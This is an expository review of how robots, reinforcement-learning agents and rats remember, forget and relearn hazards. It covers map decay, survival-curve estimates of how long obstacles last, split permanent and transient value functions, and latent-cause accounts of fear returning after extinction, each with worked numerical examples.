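An *occupancy grid* divides the ground into small cells and stores the probability p that an obstacle occupies each one. Robots often store this as log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], so that they can combine sensor readings by addition. With no information about a cell, p is 0.5 and the log-odds are 0. If a laser reading puts the chance of an obstacle at 0.7, the log-odds rise to 0.85. Three such readings raise them to 2.54, a probability of 0.93, and three later readings of 0.3 bring them back to 0.

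A laser beam also provides evidence that the cells it crosses are empty, since an obstacle would have stopped it. The robot can therefore clear an old mark from across the room, which avoids the hot stove effect for hazards its laser can detect.

The mark stays if the sensor never sees the cell again. Teixeira, Mutz and colleagues (2018), in *Map Memorization and Forgetting in the IARA Autonomous Car*, describe this problem in a self-driving car. When another vehicle overtook the car, it left a trail of "occupied" cells in a blind spot, and such a trail could stop the car from following its planned route. Their remedy, *map decay*, uses an offline map built from an earlier drive. At every update, each cell of the live map moves towards its offline value:

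live ← (10 × live + offline) / 11

The car makes 20 updates a second, so about 15% of the gap between a cell's current value and its offline value remains after one second. A cell at 0.9 with an offline value of 0.1 falls to 0.22 after one second and 0.12 after two. Where the car still detects an obstacle, new readings outweigh the decay.

The value decay that Störck and colleagues tested pulls all estimates towards a single baseline. In map decay, each cell has its own baseline from the offline map, so estimates drift towards "free" for an unseen stretch of road and towards "occupied" for an unseen wall. This can restore a wall that a faulty reading had erased. But the record of a new hole in the road, which is missing from the offline map, would also fade within seconds of the hole leaving the car's view.

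The method depends on an accurate offline map, and someone had to remove the traces of passing vehicles from that map by hand. The evidence is also limited. Teixeira and colleagues compared maps with and without decay on a recorded drive around a 3.7-kilometre campus ring road, but they didn't measure error rates.

### Learning how long obstacles last

Map decay fades a passing car and a fallen tree from the map at the same rate. In *OSCAR* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a robot instead learns a *survival curve* for each class of obstacle. The curve S(t) gives the probability that an obstacle is still there t seconds after the robot first sees it.

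The robot often leaves before the obstacle does, and then it knows only that the obstacle lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such a case *right-censored*. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics, counts the case as under observation until the robot leaves. S starts at 1, and each time an obstacle clears,

S ← S × (1 − number clearing now / number still under observation)

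Suppose a robot meets five carts. Three clear after 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and the robot stops waiting for the other two after 15 and 40 seconds. The estimated probability that a cart is still there falls to 0.8 at 10 seconds, 0.53 at 20 and 0.27 at 30. Discarding the two incomplete cases would make the estimate fall to zero at 30 seconds, as if every cart were gone by then.

Sahak and colleagues measured this error in a simulation where obstacles lasted either 5 or 250 seconds. The true average remaining time was 246.1 seconds. The robot estimated 241.4 seconds when it used the incomplete cases and 205.8 seconds when it discarded them. A robot that counts only the clearances it stayed to see underestimates how long obstacles last, so this bias is in the opposite direction to the hot stove effect.

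The curve affects the robot's route in two ways. At a blocked passage, it determines how long to wait before taking another route. For each possible limit W, the robot calculates the expected time to its goal:

J(W) = Σ (chance of clearing at time t × total time if it does) + S(W) × (total time if the robot gives up at W)

The sum covers the clearance times up to W. Suppose one of the carts above blocks a passage, the goal is 60 seconds beyond it, and a detour takes 100 seconds. If the robot waits up to 30 seconds before taking the detour, it reaches the goal in 94 seconds on average, which is faster than taking the detour immediately. If it waits only up to 10 seconds, the average is 102, because the cart usually hasn't moved by then and the robot has to take the detour anyway. If the detour took 80 seconds, the robot should take it immediately.

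The robot can also use the curve to estimate whether an obstacle it left behind is still there. If the obstacle was present at age a, and the robot would return when it reached age b, the chance that it remains is S(b)/S(a). For example, if half of all chairs are still in place after one minute and a tenth after five, a chair last seen at one minute has a 20% chance of being there at five. The planner converts this chance into an expected delay and adds it to the passage's travel time. As the memory ages, the expected delay shrinks, and the planner gradually becomes more likely to choose the passage again.

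Sahak and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,000 trips each, with about 5% of passages blocked at any time.

| Rule | Average time to goal (seconds) | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never use a blocked passage again on that trip | 3,135.7 | 13.1% |
| Always take another route | 264.7 | 100% |
| Always wait | 218.2 | 100% |
| Wait for people, avoid everything else | 210.5 | 100% |
| Survival curves, no memory of earlier obstacles | 185.9 | 100% |
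| Survival curves with memory | 160.7 | 100% |
| True lifetimes known in advance | 159.3 | 100% |

The rule in the first row makes each record permanent for the length of one trip. The robot kept deleting passages from its map until it had no route left, much as Ameloot's agent could flag all ten corridors when a single hazard moved among them. The average is very high because each failed trip counted as an hour.

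The learned curves came within 1% of the ideal after fewer than 20 observations per class, partly because the simulator drew lifetimes from distributions that never changed. If a building's cleaners started to collect stray chairs twice as often, the curve for chairs would be out of date.

A real robot also improved over 50 trips through a university atrium, eventually averaging about 200 seconds per trip and beating a robot that always waited. The researchers placed and removed most of the obstacles on a schedule taken from the simulator. In a more natural test with only people and chairs, the language model sometimes labelled them as bins or tubes, which gives the robot the wrong survival curve.

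### When to go back

OSCAR's robot can wait next to an obstacle and watch for it to clear. An agent that can test a hazard only by entering it must weigh the chance that the hazard has gone against the harm if it hasn't.

Suppose a detour costs 2 per trip, 100 trips remain, and a hit costs 50. If the hazard has gone, a single test saves 2 × 100 = 200. If it hasn't, the agent loses 50 and returns to the detour. With p as the chance that the hazard has gone, the test pays on average when

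200p > 50(1 − p), or p > 0.2

If hazards of this kind vanish at a rate of 1% a day, the chance that one has gone after t days is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which passes 0.2 on day 23. If they vanish at 0.1% a day, the chance takes more than 220 days to pass 0.2, so the agent should wait that long.

The threshold also depends on the size of the loss and on how much use the agent will get from the route. If a hit means a loss of 500, p has to exceed 0.71, which takes 125 days. The threshold is also 0.71 if the loss is 50 and the agent has only ten trips left.

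Day 23 is the first day on which testing is better than never testing, but it isn't necessarily the best day to test. The calculation also assumes that 100 trips remain on that day. If the agent instead had 100 trips left when it last saw the hazard and makes one trip a day, the potential benefit of testing shrinks as the agent waits. Testing then first becomes worthwhile on day 31, with an expected gain of only 0.3. The best day for a single test is day 54, when the expected gain is 9.5, because the lower risk of a hit outweighs the benefit lost by waiting.

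The agent also has to know the 1% rate, which may be the hardest part when the hazard is harmful. A Kaplan–Meier curve falls only when the agent sees a hazard end. An agent that flees every broken floor and never sees one repaired has only incomplete cases, so its curve stays at 1, and it treats the hazard as permanent and never retests. To avoid this, it has to see many hazards end from a distance or learn that they ended from another source, such as a building's repair log, but rare, severe hazards provide the fewest cases.

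### Blockages that repeat

A survival curve doesn't predict when a hazard will return, but many blockages follow a pattern. *Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments Estimating Patterns in Traversability Changes* (Nardi, 2019) gives the example of an office where people close their doors when they go to the kitchen for coffee. A robot that sees the kitchen open can infer that the office doors are probably closed.

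Nardi's robot counts how often each pair of passages is open or blocked at the same time. For passages i and j, it calculates

p(i and j) / [p(i) × p(j)]

The ratio is 1 if the two events are unrelated. Suppose the kitchen is open on half of all runs, an office door is closed on half, and both happen together on 40%. If they were unrelated, both would happen together on only 25% of runs, so the ratio is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. Seeing the kitchen open therefore raises the chance that the office door is closed from 50% to 80%, and the robot can update its estimate for that door without going near it.

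Nardi tested the method on maps of three offices and a hospital with simulated blockages. The robot went through the same sequence of 25 tasks and building states 20 times, for 500 runs. Nardi reports that by the end its paths were about 30% shorter on average than those of a robot that assumed every unseen passage was open. The plotted results measure the excess over the shortest possible path, so the 30% may refer to that excess rather than to total path length. Repeating the sequence made the patterns easier to learn than they would be in a real building.

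This model ignores the time of day. Another method, Frequency Map Enhancement (FreMEn), fits repeating waves to past observations and uses them to predict the state at a given time. For example, if deliveries block a corridor mostly around 8 a.m., the chance of a blockage at hour t might be

p(t) = 0.5 + 0.4 cos[2π(t − 8)/24]

This gives 0.9 at 8 a.m. and 0.1 at 8 p.m. A running average over the whole day would settle near 0.5, which is wrong at both times.

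*Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues, 2026) compares FreMEn with simpler ways of updating a map. It cites nothing later than 2019, so it doesn't cover recent methods. Over three months, a robot drove the same short path through a forest park 178 times, in daylight, in light rain and at night. The robot steered by matching its camera view to visual landmarks stored in 32 local maps. The drives produced 5,696 images, which the researchers replayed through each method in 64 simulated runs to measure how accurately it aligned the camera view with the map.

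FreMEn was the most accurate, followed by a score-based map that replaced its least useful landmarks. Both replaced 5% of their landmarks after each run. The fixed map worked well until the light changed, but failed between day and night. The map that kept only the latest view did surprisingly badly, because each new map copied the small position errors of the one before.

In the best versions of FreMEn and the score-based map, a landmark lost points when the robot matched it incorrectly, but not when the robot failed to see it. A landmark can still be there when the robot cannot see it, like a tree at night. A danger map needs the same distinction, since failing to detect a hazard is evidence that it has gone only if the sensor would probably have detected it had it still been there. The 5% replacement rate may be too high for a danger map, because a wrongly deleted hazard can damage the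 robot, whereas a wrong landmark only pushes it off course.

### A forager whose barriers move every day

*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a map is still worth keeping when part of it goes out of date every night. Each day, a simulated agent leaves home to find food on a 15-by-15 grid, where barriers fill 30% of the cells. Overnight, about 10% of the barriers move. The agent sees only the four cells next to it and works out its position by counting its own moves, 2% of which go wrong.

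The mapping agent records what it saw in each cell and on which day, and keeps these memories for up to five days. It doesn't see any one cell often enough to learn how long a barrier there lasts, so it pools all barrier memories of the same age. It then compares them with what it now sees to learn how often memories of that age are still right. If 10% of barriers move each night, a memory should be right about 90% of the time after one day and 81% after two. The agent uses these probabilities to draw a likely map, plans a path through it, and plans again if it meets an unexpected barrier.

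Over 20 days in each of 50 environments, the mapping agent needed 80 steps on average to reach the food. An agent that could smell the direction of the food, and moved at random when stuck, needed 200. An agent that repeated the previous day's path needed 209, and one with complete knowledge needed 15.5. When the barriers stayed in place and every move worked as intended, the agent that repeated its path needed only 39 steps, and the mapping agent needed 18.

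Part of the advantage came from exploration. When the mapping agent had no usable plan, it went to the cells it had visited least that day. When the smelling agent used the same strategy instead of random moves, it needed only 99 steps. That left the mapping agent, which had no sense of smell, with an advantage of 19 steps.

The agent had to keep its map up to date, and it performed worse if it stopped updating its memories after day 10. It also had to know where it was. As more of its moves went wrong, the map's advantage shrank until the smelling agent did better. In a danger map, an error of one cell would mark safe ground as dangerous and leave the hazard unmarked.

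In another test, Madani and colleagues moved the food between corners. An agent can't learn such a pattern if it discards its memories before the pattern repeats. When the food alternated between two corners, an agent with one day of memory needed 178 steps, while one with two days needed 28. When the food rotated among four corners, an agent with two days of memory needed 192 steps, while one with five days needed 33.

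The barriers only block the agent, so a wrong guess wastes a few steps. If a hit in the retest example had a penalty of 1 instead of 50, testing would be worthwhile once the chance that the hazard had gone passed 0.5%. The experiment therefore shows how to plan with memories of different ages, but not how cautious to be when a mistake causes harm.

### Learning when to overwrite

Madani and colleagues designed their agent's memory by hand. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether neural networks can learn when to replace stored information. In their Endless T-Maze, an agent sees a cue at the start of each corridor indicating whether to turn left or right at the end. Each new cue makes the previous one useless, so an agent that only has to retain a cue in a one-corridor maze has to replace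 it nine times in a maze with ten.

They compared four agents, each with a different kind of memory, and a fifth with no memory. They trained each agent ten times and tested it on 100 episodes per run. The table gives the share of episodes each agent completed.

| Memory | One corridor, length 5 | Ten corridors, length 5 | Ten corridors, random lengths up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
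| Fast and Forgetful Memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Stable Hadamard Memory | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| GTrXL, a transformer | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the memories retained a single cue perfectly, but only the LSTM could also replace cues when the corridor lengths varied. An LSTM has a *forget gate*, which calculates from the current situation how much of the old memory to keep:

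new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

Both f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the network learns how to set them. Fast and Forgetful Memory instead fades old information by a set rule. It worked when every corridor had the same length and failed when the lengths varied, which suggests that forgetting on a schedule works only if the need to forget also arises on a schedule. Shchendrigin and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a recurrent network without gates, which succeeded in far fewer settings. A network with simpler gates performed between the two.

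The maze is easier than a danger map in one important way, because a new cue signals every change. An agent gets no such signal when a hazard disappears while it is elsewhere. A second task, Color-Cubes, is closer to this situation. The agent has to find three target colours in turn among three cubes on a five-by-five grid, and the cubes sometimes jump to new cells. In the hardest version, the agent sees the new positions but not the colours, so it has to work out which cube moved and correct only that entry.

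All the agents scored zero in this version, and also in an easier one that showed the colours after each jump. The LSTM's failure may have had another cause, since it succeeded only 52% of the time with a single cube, when it had nothing to overwrite. The agents with the other three memories solved the single-cube task every time, but never the task with three moving cubes.

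## Can an agent keep a lasting estimate and a fast one at the same time?

An agent can keep both by splitting its value function into a part that changes slowly and a part that learns quickly, and acting on their sum. In tests where rewards kept switching, agents built this way adapted faster than ordinary ones. But the slow part settles at an average over everything the agent has met, so a severe but occasional danger barely affects it. To serve as a danger memory, the slow part would have to give bad outcomes more weight than good ones.

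### How the two parts work together

Silver, Sutton and Müller split a value function in this way in 2008, for a program that played Go. In 2023, Anand and Precup extended the idea to agents whose environment changes. Each state has a permanent value P(s) and a transient value T(s), and the agent uses the total:

V(s) = P(s) + T(s)

During a task, the agent changes only the transient part. It calculates the temporal-difference error δ from the total values and moves T by a fraction α of it:

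T(s) ← T(s) + αδ

T therefore learns whatever P gets wrong about the current task. The agent also stores the states it visits. When the task ends, it goes through them and moves each permanent value a small step β towards the total:

P(s) ← P(s) + β[V(s) − P(s)]

It then sets T back to zero, empties the store and starts the next task with P alone.

Suppose entering a corridor ends the episode with a loss of 10, and the lasting estimate P and the fast estimate T both start at 0. With α at 0.2, the first entry lowers T to −2, and further entries bring it close to −10. If the update at the end of the task moves P a tenth of the way toward that value, P becomes −1. In the next task the corridor is safe. T starts again at 0, so the agent's total estimate is −1. Safe visits then raise T to +1, which brings the total to 0. When that task ends, P moves a tenth of the way back, to −0.9.

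An agent that can't see when tasks change instead updates P every k steps, each time multiplying T by a factor between 0 and 1. If the agent stays out of the corridor, the corridor's total value drifts towards P. Störck and colleagues tested a similar decay towards a baseline, but here the agent learns a separate baseline for each state. Brea and colleagues' analysis of forgetting in flies supports a baseline of this kind.

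### The parallel with the brain

The design borrows from *complementary learning systems*, a theory of memory in mammals. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland describe how the neocortex gradually builds structured knowledge, while the hippocampus quickly learns the details of individual experiences and later replays them. In the split value function, P corresponds to the neocortex, T to the hippocampus, and the update at the end of a task to replay.

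Other researchers have built learning agents on the same theory. Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*, combined a deep network with a self-organising map, which assigns similar inputs to neighbouring units. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fast learner for each new task and a "meta learner" that combines what the fast learner learned with knowledge from earlier tasks.

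The brain does not separate fast and slow learning as neatly as the two-part design does. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* points out that people can also learn general patterns within minutes, and that the hippocampus seems to be involved. The theory explains where the design came from, but evidence that it works for an artificial agent has to come from mathematics and experiments.

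### What the theorems show

The method contains ordinary temporal-difference learning as a special case. If an ordinary learner starts from the permanent values P and is trained on the same data with the same step size, its estimates equal the total V at every step. Anand and Precup prove this by induction, since adding the fixed P to both sides of the update for T gives the ordinary update for V. The split therefore doesn't speed up learning within a task, and any advantage has to come from the values with which the agent starts the task.

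P converges towards the average over tasks. Before the agent has any data from the next task, that average is the single guess about it with the smallest expected squared error.

Two more theorems compare the method with ordinary learning when both methods have learned one task perfectly and then move on to another.

- **The old task.** At first the ordinary learner still has the old values and remembers them better than P does. As it learns the new task, it overwrites them. After enough new data, its expected squared error on the old task is larger than that of P.
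- **The new task.** Early on, the expected squared error of the split method has a tighter upper bound. Both bounds shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them reflects only the two starting points, and it fades as both methods learn the task. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error at every step.

Anand and Precup estimated the size of the benefit by calculating exact errors for seven artificial tasks with seven states each. The split method's advantage grew with the number of task changes and with the distance between the tasks' values.

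The proofs assume that the agent stores its values in a table, follows a fixed policy, can see when a task ends, and meets tasks drawn independently from a fixed set. They don't cover gradual change, such as wear in a robot's joints, or an agent that changes its route to avoid harm. The second gap matters a great deal for a danger memory.

### Tests with visible task boundaries

Anand and Precup first tested agents that knew when the task had changed. In five experiments the agent moved at random and only had to predict values. In two others it also had to choose its actions. They repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds.

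| Environment | What changed | Episodes between changes | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: five-by-five grid (two versions) | Rewards in the four corners | 50 | 500 |
| Prediction: the same grid, shown as images | Rewards in the four corners | 100 | 1,000 |
| Prediction: continuous square | Rewards in the four corners | 200 | 2,000 |
| Prediction: four rooms | Rewards for coloured items | 75 | 750 |
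| Control: six-by-six grid | Goals worth +1 and −1 swapped | 50 | 500 |
| Control: two rooms | Goals worth +5 and 0 swapped | 500 | 2,500 |

In the prediction tests, the split method had lower error than ordinary temporal-difference learning on tasks it wasn't currently doing, and it needed little data to adjust after a change. An ordinary learner that reset all its weights at each change carried over no outdated predictions but had to relearn everything.

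The split method also adapted faster in the control tests. In the six-by-six grid, an ordinary Q-learning agent starts each new task with a high value for the goal that has just become harmful, and it has to unlearn that value before learning the new one. The split agent's permanent values average over both tasks, so a goal worth +1 half of the time and −1 the other half has a permanent value of 0. When the task switches, the agent's estimate for that goal has to change by only 1 instead of 2.

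The permanent part therefore helps here by leaving out which goal was harmful. Similarly, in the four rooms, a blue item is worth −1 in two of the four tasks and +1 in the other two. If the tasks are equally common, the average reward for a blue item is 0, the same as for an empty cell. That average is a useful starting point for learning, but it doesn't show that blue items can be harmful.

### Tests with hidden boundaries

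In the next two experiments, the split agent received no signal when the task changed. In JellyBeanWorld, an endless grid, red items were initially worth −1 and blue items +2, and these values swapped every 150,000 steps over a run of 2.1 million. In the other experiment, the agent played simplified versions of three Atari games for 3.5 million steps, with the game chosen at random every 500,000 steps. The split agent had two neural networks, each with half as many parameters as the DQN used for comparison.

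The split agent did better than DQN in both experiments, by a large margin in JellyBeanWorld and a smaller one in the Atari games. It also beat two stronger competitors:

- **DQN with a large replay buffer.** Its old samples went out of date when the task changed and held back its learning.
- **DQN with a separate output for each task.** This agent knew which task it was in, but the outputs shared a set of features that kept changing, so the output for an inactive task no longer fitted them when that task returned.

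The split agent's advantage depended on network size. When Anand and Precup used full-sized networks for both parts and gave DQN the same total number of parameters, DQN learned slowly at first, then caught up and was still level with the split agent after six million steps. They conclude that the split helps when the agent is small compared with the complexity of its environment, and makes no difference otherwise.

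The schedule for updating P also needs some tuning. In the six-by-six grid with hidden boundaries, most combinations of k and the decay factor beat Q-learning, and every k tested had at least one decay factor that did.

### Giving each part its own features

The 2023 design used the same features to describe states in both parts. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) gives each part its own features. In a city, for example, the permanent features should describe the street map, and the transient features should describe a road that is blocked today. When the road reopens, the agent should return smoothly to its usual route.

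A chain of 20 states illustrated the benefit. Each state's value was the sum of a fixed curve and a second curve whose weight changed with every task. The permanent part settled after one task when it could use only the fixed curve, but when it could use both, it kept absorbing some of the latest task's weight and never settled.

In a second chain, which had seven states, the two ends gave rewards of 1 and 0.1, and these rewards swapped places every 50 episodes. The agent with separate features readjusted within five episodes of each swap. The researchers had helped it a lot by tying the single feature in its transient part to the location of the reward. The test therefore shows how quickly an agent can adapt with suitable features, but not whether it could find them itself.

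A new theorem extends the convergence guarantee from tables to linear combinations of features, even when the lasting and fast estimates use different features. It still assumes a fixed policy, visible boundaries between tasks, and tasks that are drawn independently.

For larger problems, the permanent part is a neural network and the transient part is a kind of table. The agent turns each observation into a set of tokens, such as "tree at this position", and uses a hashing method that tends to put similar sets in the same bin. Each bin has a limited number of slots, one per observation. The agent estimates an observation's value by combining the value in its own slot with those in the rest of the bin, using an adjustable weight for its own slot. Each update changes only a few slots, so it interferes with other estimates much less than an update to shared network weights would.

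The researchers compared this agent with PQN, a deep Q-learning method that learns from many copies of an environment at once. In a small task built from photographs, the best action changed every 100,000 steps without any signal. The new agent recovered quickly after each change, while PQN recovered slowly. Adding elastic weight consolidation to PQN or regularly resetting some of its units didn't help. In a separate test, the new agent also adapted faster than three methods that were told when the task changed.

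The largest test used Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements. With 1,024 copies running in parallel, the new agent reached a score of 10 in under 50 million steps, half as many as PQN needed. It reached 15 within 150 million steps, while PQN needed over 200 million. However, each run took about twice as long in real time, which roughly cancels the advantage at a score of 10. The game's rules also stayed the same, so the result is better evidence of efficient learning than of adaptation to change.

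Using separate features for the permanent and transient parts could be a risk in a danger memory, because the split determines in advance what can become permanent. If an oil spill shows up only in the transient features, the permanent part can never record it.

### What happens to a rare danger

None of these experiments measured how well an agent remembers a rare, severe hazard, but we can work out what would happen from the theorems. If a corridor is worth −10 in one task in 20 and 0 in the rest, the permanent value settles at the average, −0.5.

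The theorem about old tasks still holds. The table shows each method's squared error in estimating the corridor's value in the old task, after the ordinary learner has fully learned a randomly drawn new task.

| Old task | Ordinary learning | Permanent value |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor dangerous (−10) | 95 | 90.25 |
| Corridor safe (0) | 5 | 0.25 |

The permanent value has a lower error in both rows by 4.75, the variance of the corridor's value across tasks. For the dangerous task, this is only a 5% improvement. The method retains more than ordinary learning does, as the theorem guarantees, but it still loses 95% of the danger, so its estimate is almost useless as a warning.

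The split agent gains little when the hazard returns. With a step size of 0.2, the first strike lowers its estimate from −0.5 to −2.4, while an ordinary learner that starts from 0 reaches −2. The split agent gets down to −8 after seven strikes, one fewer than the ordinary learner needs.

If the agent can't tell which task it is in, the average of −0.5 is the correct expected value of one trip down the corridor, and a detour worth −1 would be the worse choice. The average misleads if −10 understates the harm, since a robot that breaks in the twentieth task collects no reward from later tasks. It also misleads if the agent has a clue about which task it is in, because the right value is then close to either −10 or 0.

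In practice, an agent that avoids harm could end up with a permanent value even closer to zero than −0.5. The agent updates P once for every stored visit, so P moves further for states it visits often. Suppose it enters the corridor twice in a dangerous task before it learns to stay away, and 50 times in a safe one. Even if those two visits brought its estimate to −10, P would settle near −0.02. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because it assumes a fixed policy, so the agent keeps entering the corridor however much it gets hurt.

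With hidden boundaries, the agent can also forget a danger that is still there. In JellyBeanWorld, the agent updated P every 10,000 steps, and the decay factors tested included 0.75. With those settings and a table of values, a transient value of −9.5 shrinks to about −1.3 after 70,000 steps without a visit. This brings the total to about −1.8. If the detour is worth −2, the agent then goes back into the corridor less than halfway through a 150,000-step task.

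The hashed table has a related weakness. When a bin is full, the program discards the entry the agent has gone longest without using. The agent never refreshes observations from places it avoids, so they are among the first to be discarded.

### What a cautious version would have to change

The dilution comes from squared error, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A permanent value of −0.5 is 9.5 too high for the one dangerous task in 20 and 0.5 too low for the 19 safe ones. The dangerous task pulls the estimate down with a force of 0.05 × 9.5, and the safe tasks pull it up with a force of 0.95 × 0.5. Both equal 0.475, so the estimate stays at −0.5.

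A cautious version could multiply every downward correction to P by a weight w. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that learning from errors weighted unevenly in this way converges to an *expectile*, a generalisation of the average that leans towards the better or the worse outcomes. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had already used this idea in a form of Q-learning that passes each temporal-difference error through a non-linear function before learning from it.

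If a danger worth −10 is present in a fraction p of tasks, the permanent value settles at

P = −10 × wp / (wp + 1 − p)

| Weight on downward corrections | Danger in 1 task in 20 | Danger in 1 task in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| 19 | −5 | −0.19 |
| 171 | −9 | −1.46 |

A larger weight slows the dilution but doesn't stop it, so the designer needs some idea of how rare the danger is. The same is true of conditional value at risk (CVaR), another cautious measure, which averages only the worst outcomes. The average of the worst 5% of tasks is −10 if the danger is present in one task in 20, but only −0.2 if it is present in one in 1,000. CVaR is also harder to learn. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) explains that an agent can learn an expectile directly from samples by reducing a suitable loss, but that CVaR has no such loss. The paper's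 method for CVaR has to learn two quantities at different speeds. Only a rule like worst-case Q-learning, which never raises an estimated value, keeps the full −10 however rare the danger is.

The theory of complementary learning systems suggests another way to get the same effect. According to Kumaran and colleagues, replay lets the brain weight experiences by its goals rather than by how often they occurred. An agent that replayed samples from the dangerous task 19 times as often when updating P would also arrive at −5. Anand and Precup leave for future work the question of what to transfer to the permanent part and when.

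The extra weight on bad errors should apply only to the permanent part. If the transient part keeps learning from good and bad errors equally, the total can still reach the true value of the current task. But the agent's starting estimate is less accurate on average. With P at −5, the expected squared error at the start of a task is 25, compared with 4.75 for the plain average and 9.5 for ordinary learning. The cautious version loses the advantage that the theorems establish, but it has a smaller error in the task where an error does the most harm.

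It also brings back the hot stove effect. In a safe task, the agent has to learn a transient correction of +5 before it treats the corridor as safe, and it can learn this only by going in. If the detour is worth −2, the agent takes it instead, even in the 19 tasks out of 20 where the corridor is safe. An agent that could infer the hidden situation, or *latent cause*, behind what it observes could keep a value of −10 for the dangerous situation and 0 for the safe one.

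## Can an old fear be suppressed without being erased?

An animal can stop showing a fear while the memory behind it survives. Rats that no longer react to a warning tone often fear it again weeks later, even though no new harm has followed it. One theory is that the animal keeps separate danger estimates for different situations and acts on the one that fits the situation it thinks it is in. An artificial agent built this way could treat a situation as safe without deleting an earlier estimate that it was dangerous, but if it misjudged the situation, it would act on the wrong estimate.

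### How fear returns after extinction

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then gets a mild electric shock to its feet. After a few pairings it freezes at the tone, and researchers measure its fear by how much of the time it stays motionless. They then play the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the rat gradually freezes less. Psychologists call this decline extinction.

A rat that has learned to fear a tone paired with shock gradually stops fearing it when the tone is repeated without the shock. The simplest explanation is that the rat unlearns the danger. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the tone has a single value, the strength of the shock it predicts. That value is a running average, so each tone without a shock lowers it, and it stays low until another shock follows the tone.

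Real fears can come back after extinction even if the tone and the shock never occur together again. Fear may return simply because time has passed (*spontaneous recovery*), because the animal hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened (*renewal*), or because it gets a shock without the tone (*reinstatement*). Some record of the original learning must therefore have survived extinction.

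Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, measured how long fear takes to return. They used the cage as the cue. Rats got shocks there, spent 30 minutes in it without shocks the next day, and froze little in a test the day after that. The researchers then retested four groups of six to nine rats, one group each after 7, 14, 21 and 28 days. Fear had returned only in the groups retested after 21 and 28 days.

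In a second experiment, some rats went back to the cage for three minutes on days 7, 14 and 21 as a reminder that it was safe. By day 28, their fear had not returned, but fear had returned in rats left in their home cages.

### One value for each hidden situation

Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, explain these results with latent causes, or hidden situations. Each cause k has its own value for the tone, w_k. Unlike the split value function, which adds a slow estimate to a fast one, this model lets the animal keep a full-strength danger value beside a value of zero. On each trial, the animal does three things:

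1. It estimates how likely each known cause is to be active, favouring those that have been active often and recently. It also allows a small chance that a new cause is at work.
2. It compares the outcome with what each cause predicted and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If every known cause predicted badly, a new one becomes the most likely.
3. It moves each cause's value towards r, the strength of the shock that actually follows, in proportion to the probability q_k that the cause is active:

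w_k ← w_k + ηq_k(r − w_k)

The shock it expects is the average of all the values, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the tone has a value of 1 under the old cause and would start at 0 under a new one. Before the trial, the animal assigns a 90% probability to the old cause. The likelihood of an outcome under each cause is proportional to exp(−error²/2σ²), where σ² = 0.1. The learning rate is η = 0.2.

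| What follows the tone | Probability of the old cause | Old cause's value afterwards | Value in a single-value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 6% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Half-strength shock | 90% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When the shock stops abruptly, the new cause explains its absence much better than the old one does, so the old value hardly changes. A half-strength shock is equally far from both predictions and doesn't favour either cause, so the animal keeps believing in the old one. The old value then falls about eight times as much, even though the surprise was only half as large. In the simulations by Gershman and colleagues, the switch takes longer than in this example. The animal usually assigns a single tone without a shock to the old cause, and infers a new one only when the errors persist.

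The model explains how fear recovers over time without changing any value. It weights each past trial by one over the time since it happened. Suppose a rat had one shock trial on Monday and one safe trial on Tuesday. On Wednesday the weights are 1/2 and 1, so the dangerous cause has a probability of 33% (leaving out the chance of a new cause). Thirty days after the safe trial, the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, and the probability is 49%. The expected shock rises from 0.33 to 0.49 only because the two trials are now almost equally old. The model predicts that fear never recovers completely, but Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that a few experiments seem to show complete recovery.

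A drug experiment supports the third step, in which the animal mainly changes the memory it believes is relevant. Haubrich and colleagues gave rats a three-minute reminder of the cage and then cycloheximide, which blocks the protein production that memories seem to need after recall. Rats that had not gone through extinction later froze less than untreated rats, while those that had froze more. The drug seems to have weakened whichever memory was dominant, which was the fear memory in the first group and the memory that the cage was safe in the second. However, researchers still dispute how such drugs affect the brain.

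### Phasing the shocks out

If stopping the shocks abruptly protects the old fear by creating a new cause, stopping them gradually should weaken it. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this prediction. Rats learned to fear a tone from three pairings with a shock and heard the tone 24 more times the next day. One group got no more shocks. A second group got shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became less frequent. A third got them on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent. No group got shocks on the last nine tones.

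The researchers tested some rats 30 days later. They gave others two shocks without the tone and tested them the next day. The table shows how much of the tone the rats spent frozen.

| Shocks during extinction | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction (second experiment) | After two shocks without the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Increasingly rare | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
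| Increasingly frequent | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

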